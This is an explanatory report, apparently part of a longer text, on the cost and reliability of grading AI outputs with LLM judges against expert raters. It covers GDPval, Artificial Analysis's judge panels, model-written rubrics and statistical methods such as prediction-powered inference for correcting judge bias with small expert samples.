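A professional's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at the median wage for the occupation. If every comparison took that long, testing one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000, and testing all seven models would cost $1.2 million. The true cost may be lower, since graders could rank several files in one sitting and probably worked faster the second time, but experienced professionals charge more than the median wage.

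The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Another group of experts reviewed a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of their ratings. One expert's judgment is therefore a weak guide to which file is better, even among people from the same occupation.

OpenAI also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. Its agreement with the professionals was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% among the professionals themselves. Each verdict scores 1 if it prefers the model, 0.5 if it is a tie and 0 if it prefers the human. Agreement is one minus the difference between two scores, so a tie and a preference for either side have an agreement of 0.5.

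The five-point gap is hard to interpret because the measure doesn't correct for chance. GPT-4o beat the professionals in only 12.5% of comparisons. If another 10% were ties, a grader that always chose the human's work would agree with the professional graders 82.5% of the time on GPT-4o. For a model that wins half its comparisons, the same strategy would score 50%. An average over weak and strong models is therefore a poor guide to how well the grader judges the strong ones, which are the ones people want to compare.

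The automated grader agreed least with the professionals on work by OpenAI's own capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own answers. The grader also couldn't reliably assess 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as needing internet access. The researchers recommend human graders and don't consider the automated one a full substitute.

### GDPval-AA: the same tasks without the professionals

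OpenAI published the 220 tasks, so others could run them without paying professionals. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, did this under the name GDPval-AA. An LLM judge compares two models' files for the same task and picks the better submission. A program turns these choices into Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. A model rated 400 points above another is expected to win about 91% of their comparisons.

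In the first version, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge. The company tested it extensively, according to *Artificial Analysis*, notes on a podcast with the company's George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith. The notes give no agreement figures.

In April 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI at work, objected to the GDPval-AA benchmark. He said that having Gemini 3.1 judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing" and called for people to stop reporting the results, according to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026). That claim goes too far, since GPT-5 agreed with professionals more often than not on the same tasks. But he was right that a single judge's preferences could shape the whole ranking and that developers can train on public questions.

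Two months later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a second version with a rotating panel of judges and made it 20% of its overall index, more than any other test. It also set human performance at 1,000 points. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 1,818. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 818 points means the judges would prefer Fable's work to a professional's about 99% of the time.

Mollick objected again on the day of the announcement. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that he was concerned about the AI judges and the unclear human rating. The second concern is more serious. Models had improved a great deal since professionals judged Opus 4.1 to be roughly their equal, so a large lead over professionals is plausible. But the same lead would appear if LLM judges gave documents higher scores just for being formatted the way LLMs format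 them. Only professionals could determine which explanation is right.

The current version replaces the human reference point with a DeepSeek model set at 1,600. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the three judges are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. A program picks only one of them to judge each comparison, so a model related to one of the judges is still evaluated about a third of the time by a judge that may favor it.

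The results don't suggest strong favouritism. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, but Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1,857) and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,856) are well within the margin of error of about 26 points either way, and neither company has a model on the panel. The margin accounts only for the random selection of comparisons, not for any error that all three judges share.

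Artificial Analysis describes blind comparisons and a balanced choice of tasks, but doesn't report testing the panel's judgments against those of professionals. OpenAI's 65.7% doesn't apply to the panel, because it comes from a different judge that compared models with people. At OpenAI's cost of $86 per comparison, having professionals repeat 200 of the panel's comparisons would cost about $17,000 and measure agreement to within seven percentage points. Artificial Analysis has meanwhile cut the benchmark's share of its index to 10% in version 4.3 and removed it in version 5.0.

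### Criteria written by models

Writing the rubrics is the largest expense in the earlier table, so some teams have a model write them too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes those written by experts, by LLMs and by both. The Japanese version of HealthBench used both. GPT-5.5 drafted criteria, and a physician decided on each one.

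*DRBench Pro* does without experts at this stage. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, used it to test 16 AI agents that search for information and write long reports. They built it as follows:

1. A program starts from a Wikipedia article and follows its links for up to three steps, while Claude Opus 4.8 selects the links worth keeping.
2. Claude groups related branches and writes a research question for each group.
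3. Claude turns each link into a criterion, which requires the report to cover the relationship between the two linked subjects.
4. The agents see only the question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks their reports against the criteria.

This produced 144 questions and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per question. No group of experts in this section wrote criteria in nearly as much detail. Judging all 2,304 reports cost $629, or about 27 cents each. Even at ten seconds per criterion, an expert would have needed nearly 2,000 hours.

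The judge's macro-F1 against human labels was 0.893, well above HealthBench's figure. That makes sense, because checking whether a report mentions a relationship takes little judgement. But the human check covered only 12 reports, about 0.5% of the total. Labelling every criterion for those reports would produce thousands of labels, but they would cover at most 12 of the 144 questions.

The larger weakness of the criteria is that no professional decided these facts belong in a good report. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall coverage, at 57%, but an expert might consider much of what it missed irrelevant to the question. For example, a criterion about the old address in the warfarin patient's record could be perfectly checkable and still worthless.

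Criteria written by a model may also favour that model or others from the same family. Wang and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark of research reports because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers, then scored far ahead of the other models. In *DRBench Pro*, a Claude model wrote the questions and another Claude model came first. Every criterion is tied to a Wikipedia passage, which limits how far the criteria can favour Claude, but Claude also chose which links mattered. Huang and colleagues could test for this bias by having another company's model write some of the questions and checking whether Claude's lead shrinks.

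### How a benchmark ages

Expert-written criteria also go out of date. If medical guidance on a drug changes, a model that follows the new guidance loses points, and the score doesn't show why. Legal criteria probably go out of date more often, because statutes change often and *PRBench* covers 114 countries and territories. Finding its outdated criteria means rereading all 19,356, which would take 323 hours at one minute each. At $100 an hour, that is about $32,000, so the experts' work is not quite a one-time cost.

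Some criteria were incomplete from the start. The legal AI company Harvey had experts compare equally comprehensive answers to legal tasks and found that invented facts were a main reason for preferring one answer to the other, but its rubrics gave them too little weight. Artificial Analysis, which runs a version of Harvey's benchmark, responded by adding a separate check in which one judge lists statements that the source documents don't support and a second tries to refute each objection. An answer with even one serious fabrication now scores zero on the main measure, however many criteria it meets. A similar rule would also give a zero to the HealthBench reply that recommends a double dose of warfarin. The improvement came from asking experts which answer they preferred, a method that *JudgmentBench* also found more informative than its rubrics.

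Replacing the judge can change scores even when the criteria stay the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders of three tests with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. These small changes are reassuring, but the tests use questions with known answers, which leave a judge little to decide. Judges can differ more in strictness on open-ended work. For GDP.pdf, a rubric-based test of reading long documents, the company warns that its scores aren't comparable with those of the test's creator, which uses a different judge and supplies the documents in a different format.

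Keeping the old judge preserves comparability, but the judge may be less reliable on newer models. Artificial Analysis still uses GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to grade the models of late 2026 on HealthBench. The physicians' grades behind the 0.709 figure are for answers from much weaker systems. Results from GDPval suggest that agreement will be lower on stronger ones, because both the automated grader and the professionals agreed most on the least capable models, whose faults were easy to see.

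Public benchmarks also become less useful once developers can train on them. Wang and colleagues keep half of *ProfBench* private, and Akyürek and colleagues hold back a further set of tasks to detect leaks. But keeping criteria private prevents outside experts from pointing out any that are wrong or outdated.

A team can reuse old criteria, but to test the judge on a new system, it needs experts to grade a random sample of that system's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. It should repeat the test whenever the judge or the kind of text changes.

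## How many expert ratings are still needed: statistical theory

A team can have an LLM judge rate every text and experts rate a small random sample, then use the experts' ratings to correct the judge's average. A short formula gives the number of expert ratings this takes.

### Why more automated ratings don't remove bias

Suppose physicians would accept 70% of a hospital's AI-written summaries. An LLM judge passes 95% of the summaries that physicians would accept (its sensitivity) but rejects only 60% of those they would reject (its specificity). Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the share that such a judge passes on average:

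share passed = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Here that is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.785, so the judge overstates the system's quality by 8.5 percentage points. Chance moves the result by about 1.8 points either way with 2,000 summaries and by 0.2 with 200,000. A larger sample brings the result closer to 78.5%, which makes it look more certain but does not correct the 8.5-point error.

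The bias also changes with the system being evaluated. If physicians accepted 90% of the summaries, the same judge would pass 89.5%, so a 20-point improvement would look like an 11-point one.

This judge agrees with the physicians on 84.5% of summaries, but even with agreement that high, its scores can be far off. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge with 85% agreement can misstate a system's score by as much as 15 points in either direction. In the worst case, the judge's raw scores are sure to rank two systems correctly only if the systems differ by more than 30 points.

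A judge can even reverse the ranking of the systems it evaluates. Suppose it answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks a system right whenever their answers match. Two systems correctly answer every question the judge does. The first also correctly answers 5% of the questions that the judge gets wrong, measured as a share of the whole test, so it matches the judge 95% of the time. The second does the same for 10% of the test and matches the judge only 90% of the time. The second system is better but scores lower, because its extra correct answers are marked wrong. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this with real models. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of a multiple-choice test correctly, but using its answers as the key badly distorted the ranking of ten leading models of 2024.

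### Correcting the judge with a random sample

The correction takes five steps:

1. The judge rates all N texts.
2. A program draws n of them at random.
3. Experts rate those n texts without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. The team subtracts the judge's average on the n texts from the experts' average on the same texts.
5. It adds this gap to the judge's average on all N texts.

Suppose the judge passes 78.5% of 2,000 summaries. Physicians rate 200 of them and accept 71%, while the judge passes 80% of the same 200. The judge's rate is 9 points higher than the physicians', so subtracting 9 points from 78.5% gives a corrected estimate of 69.5%.

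The same sum can start from the physicians' average:

estimate = experts' average on n + (judge's average on N − judge's average on n)

The judge passed a slightly higher share of the 200 than of the whole set, which suggests the sample was a little better than average, so the physicians' 71% is lowered by 1.5 points. The judge's bias is in both of its averages, so it cancels out.

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method as **prediction-powered inference** in 2023. An equivalent method from 2018 used older automatic scores, such as ROUGE. According to Dorner and colleagues, it increased the effective number of human ratings by only about 10%, because those scores predicted human ratings poorly.

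A later version multiplies the adjustment in brackets by a weight. A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and a weight of 1 gives the estimate above. The estimate is most precise when the weight equals the covariance between the judge's and experts' scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. For the judge in the example, this weight is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 70.0%. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the experts' ratings alone. With a weight of 1, it is less precise whenever the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation below 0.5.

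Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives the same correction by treating the ratings that experts didn't give as missing data. A model predicts the expert rating of every text from the judge's score. The estimator then adds the prediction errors on the rated texts, each divided by the probability of selecting that text. Statisticians call this **doubly robust** because the estimate is valid if either the prediction model or the selection probabilities are correct. The team knows the probabilities because it sets them, so the estimate remains valid however bad the judge is. With equal probabilities and the judge's own score as the prediction, the formula reduces to the five steps.

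The guarantee holds only if the experts rate a random sample. If physicians skip the longest records, the team measures the judge's error only on the easier ones. The judge's model and prompt must also stay the same for all the texts. The team shouldn't tune the prompt on the ratings it uses for the correction, because the judge would then look more accurate on those texts than on the rest.

The correction also treats the experts' ratings as the truth. Physicians often disagree, though, and Kim's method doesn't account for unreliable raters. If the physicians on a panel are all too lenient, the corrected estimate will be too lenient as well.

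### Why each system needs its own sample

A team that compares two systems might hope to measure the judge's errors on one and reuse them for the other. Fiedler's formula can be turned around for this purpose:

true share = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hospital's system, this gives (0.785 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.70, which is correct. Now suppose physicians would accept only 65% of a second system's summaries, but its errors are harder to spot, so the judge rejects only 40% of the bad summaries. The judge then passes 82.8% of the second system's summaries. Correcting that figure with the sensitivity and specificity measured on the first system gives about 78%, so the second system seems 8 points better than the first when it is 5 points worse.

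Fiedler found a reversal like this with real data. A judge's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1, is 0 if the judge guesses and 1 if it is perfect. On biology questions from a public test, one judge scored 0.09 on this measure for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. A shared correction put the worse model ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. In simulations with a similar gap between the two models, the shared correction was further from the truth than the judge's raw scores. A team can therefore get the saving only if it has already checked the judge on both systems, which requires expert ratings for both.

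### The number of expert ratings

Kim's variance formula shows how many expert ratings a study needs. Let n* be the **effective sample size**, the number of expert ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge. For a share near 70%, an n* of 200 gives a margin of error of about 6 points. Let r² be the squared correlation between the judge's and experts' scores, which is the share of the variation in expert scores that the judge's scores predict. The correction reaches the desired precision when

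1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − r²) × (N − n)/n]

The 1 inside the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if experts rated all N texts. The other term is the penalty for the texts they didn't rate, which is small if the judge predicts their ratings well. Solving for n gives

n = n* × N × (1 − r²) / (N − n* × r²)

With n* = 200, r² = 0.70 and N = 2,000, this is 120,000 / 1,860, or 65 expert ratings instead of 200. As N grows, n falls toward a floor of n* × (1 − r²), which is 60 here and would be 150 if r² were 0.25.

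The next table shows what these designs cost if, as before, an expert rating takes ten minutes at $100 an hour and an automated rating costs 5 cents.

| Texts the judge rates | Expert ratings, r² = 0.70 | Total cost | Expert ratings, r² = 0.25 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $3,330 | 200 | $3,330 |
| 400 | 93 | $1,570 | 172 | $2,890 |
| 1,000 | 70 | $1,220 | 158 | $2,680 |
| 2,000 | 65 | $1,180 | 154 | $2,670 |
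| 10,000 | 61 | $1,520 | 151 | $3,020 |

Increasing the number of texts the automated judge scores from 2,000 to 10,000 costs another $400 and saves only three or four expert ratings. A good judge reduces the cost by almost two-thirds, and a weak one by a fifth.

Results from earlier sections suggest that both values of r² are realistic. The counts that Collaco and colleagues report for their judge of patient messages imply an r² of 0.70 for whether a response was faulty. o3-mini's scores of hospital summaries had an estimated correlation of 0.69 with a panel of physicians (r² = 0.48) and about 0.51 with a single physician (r² = 0.26). A study that has one physician rate each summary should plan with the lower figure.

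Raw agreement is a poor guide to r². The judge in the 70% example agrees with physicians 84.5% of the time, but its r² is only 0.38. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can have any agreement rate from 50% up to just under 100% and still save no expert ratings, because its verdicts can be uncorrelated with the experts'.

A team has to estimate r² from a pilot, and small pilots give imprecise estimates. If 30 texts give an r² of 0.70, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.85. If the true value is 0.50, a team that plans for 0.70 and collects 65 expert ratings gets the precision of 126 ratings instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. With 0.46, the hospital would need 114 expert ratings and spend about $2,000, still well below $3,330.

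### The limit for systems as good as the judge

As a system improves, a judge tends to become less useful for measuring it. In the earlier example, r² falls from 0.70 to 0.21 as the patient-message assistant improves until only 2% of its responses are faulty. An effective sample size of 200 then requires at least 158 expert ratings, up from 60.

Dorner and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. It applies under four conditions:

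- The experts and the judge both give yes-or-no verdicts.
- The team draws the texts for the experts uniformly at random, without adapting its choice to earlier ratings.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the content of each text.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the experts accept the system's output.

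Under these conditions, r² is at most 0.5. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no unbiased method can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Using a judge can therefore reduce the number of expert ratings needed by at most half, however many texts the judge rates.

To see why, suppose experts would reject 20 of 1,000 summaries. They accept 98%, so a judge that meets the last condition disagrees with them on at least 20 summaries. If the judge catches all 20 bad summaries, every disagreement is a false alarm, so at least half of its flags are wrong. If it misses five, it has 15 correct flags and at least 15 false alarms, so at least half are still wrong. When faults are rare, r² is roughly the share of flags that are right multiplied by the share of faults caught. At most half the flags are right, so r² can't rise much above one half.

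The last condition is meant to describe a judge no more capable than the system it evaluates, which is a fair reading when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. But the condition can also hold for a very capable judge, because experts disagree with each other. On HealthBench, even the best possible judge could match a single physician's verdict only 88.75% of the time. If physicians disagreed as often about a system whose answers they passed 90% of the time, no judge could save more than half of the ratings.

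In practice the savings have been smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain from using several judges on a multiple-choice test and a set of chat conversations. Adding a judge helped less than doubling the expert sample in every case except one, in which leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In the earlier studies they cite, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50%. These models are now old, but the limit still applies to newer judges if the systems they evaluate improve just as quickly.

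The best way around the limit is to make judging easier than the task itself. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum gain rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. A physician's checklist for each patient record could have this effect. Having the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no also helps somewhat.

Another option is to accept a little bias in exchange for less random error. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. Because a small expert sample can produce implausible estimates of the judge's error rates, they restrict these rates to ranges calculated from the expert-rated texts. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that also divides the texts by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to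 about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, roughly what 40% more expert ratings would achieve. The gains were largest with few expert ratings. However, the method's estimates are not guaranteed to be right on average.

### Choosing which texts the experts rate

Expert ratings are more useful for texts where the automated judge predicts them poorly. There is reason to expect the judge's accuracy to vary, since agreement between LLMs and experts varied greatly across the 21 aspects in the study of empathic communication.

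Kim works through a case with two groups of 500 texts and a target of 200 effective ratings. The judge's r² is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The design that needs the fewest expert ratings samples each group at a rate proportional to the square root of 1 − r². Experts then rate 33 texts from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 102 ratings, and a badly chosen split, with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second, would take 195. When calculating the overall average, the team has to weight each group by its share of all the texts, or the group with more expert ratings will count too much.

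The savings over equal rates are modest. In Kim's most favourable case, with an r² of 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, they reached 12.9%. With r² values of 0.6 and 0.3, they were just over 2%. A team with only a rough idea of r² in each group loses little by sampling at random.

Kim's calculation assumes that expert ratings vary equally in both groups. When faults are rare, a team can do much better by grouping texts by the judge's verdict. In the case with 2% faulty responses, the judge flags about 71 of every 1,000 responses, of which 18 are faulty, and passes 929, of which two are faulty. Suppose experts rate 84 flagged responses and 116 passed ones from a pool of 2,000. Those 200 ratings estimate the overall fault rate about as precisely as 700 ratings of randomly chosen responses. This gain exceeds Dorner and colleagues' limit, but their theorem doesn't cover unequal sampling.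 The design is still weak at finding faults the judge misses, because in nearly four out of five such studies the 116 passed responses would include no faulty ones.

Metric Match also chooses which texts experts rate, but it estimates how closely a judge agrees with the experts, not how good the system is. Across 75 combinations of judges and rating sets, its estimates were on average 18.7% closer to the truth than those from random samples. Unell and colleagues deliberately accept some bias because an unbiased estimate from very few ratings can vary too much to be useful. Their method could help a team decide whether a judge is worth using. The ratings it collects shouldn't be reused in the correction, which needs texts drawn with known probabilities.

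### Adapting the choice as ratings come in

Platforms that rank many models often choose each comparison based on earlier results, for example by focusing on closely ranked models, but the rankings can still be very uncertain. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, cite a mathematics leaderboard from October 2026 on which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

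Ordinary prediction-powered inference fails when pairs of models are chosen adaptively, because it assumes that each pair had a fixed chance of selection. PP-Rank, the method in this paper, corrects for this by dividing each human judgement's contribution by the probability that its pair would be chosen at that moment. A comparison that had a 5% chance of selection counts 20 times, which makes up for similar comparisons that no human judged. PP-Rank also gives the automated judge less weight on pairs of models where the judge predicts human preferences poorly.

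The team tested this in a simulation with ten models and 10,000 comparisons per trial. Choosing pairs at random, without a judge, correctly established the best model in 38% of trials. Concentrating on pairs that included a possible winner raised this to 52%, and adding the judge's predictions raised it to 74%. In a related test, ordinary prediction-powered intervals should have contained the true difference between two models 90% of the time. For the worst-affected pair, they almost never did, while PP-Rank's intervals did 88% of the time.

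The human preferences in these trials came from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answer people prefer. The test therefore shows that the statistics work, but not how well a judge predicts real experts. The trials were also far larger than most expert studies. At the pace of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, 10,000 comparisons would take 320 hours.

Sargent and colleagues also report cost savings of up to 53%, but these come from running expensive models less often, which doesn't reduce the number of human judgements. The 53% saving also requires a perfect judge. The saving was 14% with a mediocre judge and almost nothing with a useless one. The paper proves that if the chance of asking people about a given pair shrinks to zero, the usual gain in precision from more data is lost. This holds however good the judge is, as long as human preferences are partly unpredictable.

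### Testing whether a judge can replace an expert

Some teams want to stop collecting expert ratings altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for that decision. It needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 texts, and works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each text, check whether the judge or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters' ratings.
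3. Calculate the share of texts on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the rater's share, because human ratings cost more. The judge "wins" if its share is still significantly higher.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
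6. Accept the judge as a replacement if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The test compares the judge with one more human rater, which is what a team would otherwise use. Its result is a pass or a fail, whereas people can disagree about whether a kappa of 0.6 is good enough. Calderon and colleagues tried it on ten datasets, some rated by experts and others by crowd workers. The leading closed models of the time, such as GPT-4o, passed on eight.

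However, a judge can pass the test and still miss every critical error. Suppose three physicians and a judge rate 100 summaries, five of which omit a critical warning. The physicians catch all five omissions and the judge misses them all, but all four agree on the other 95 summaries. The judge then does at least as well as each physician on 95% of the summaries, and each physician does at least as well as the judge on 100%. With an allowance of 20 percentage points, the judge needs to beat only 80%, so it easily wins against all three. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modification for data in which one verdict is rare. A safety team should also count the missed omissions directly.

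If three physicians each rate 100 summaries for the test, at ten minutes per summary, they work 50 hours, which costs $5,000 at $100 an hour. That is over four times the cost of the corrected study with 65 expert ratings. The test saves money only if the team then uses the judge many times without experts, and its result may not hold for a new system whose errors are harder to spot. The correction doesn't require the judge to pass any test, because a weak judge just saves fewer expert ratings.

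### Warnings about small samples

The formulas for precision assume that a study has enough expert ratings for its averages to behave predictably. A sample of 65 is usually enough for a score from 1 to 5, but not for rare faults. If 2% of summaries are dangerous, about 27% of samples of that size contain none, and the corrected estimate would then be close to zero.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to find where the usual methods fail. The resulting software, evalstats, will not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human ratings. That is the minimum for calculating anything, and far too few for a precise result. Arawjo also advises that a judge is worth using if r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

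Kim is more permissive, arguing that even a modest r² saves some expert ratings. By the formula, a judge with an r² of 0.2 that rates 2,000 texts reduces the expert ratings needed from 200 to 164, which saves about $500 after paying for the judge. But the formula leaves out the error in estimating the judge's weight from a small sample, which can cancel a gain this small. Arawjo's threshold is therefore safer for small studies.

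Many researchers report high agreement between a judge and human raters, then run significance tests on the judge's raw scores as if people had given them. In the same simulations, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", for many measures of agreement on numerical scores. One plausible reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a slight bias toward one system looks statistically significant. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a real judge with "substantial" agreement produced a difference between systems that looked highly significant but didn't exist.

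Standard confidence intervals can also be too narrow when there are few ratings. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends Bayesian models that analyse human and automated scores together. The models estimate how much each score depends on who gave it, which system wrote the text and how long the text is, and they give a range of plausible values for each effect. A hospital could use one to find out whether its automated judge disagrees with physicians at random or consistently favours long summaries. If it favours long summaries, the hospital could change the judge's instructions, then have physicians rate a new random sample.
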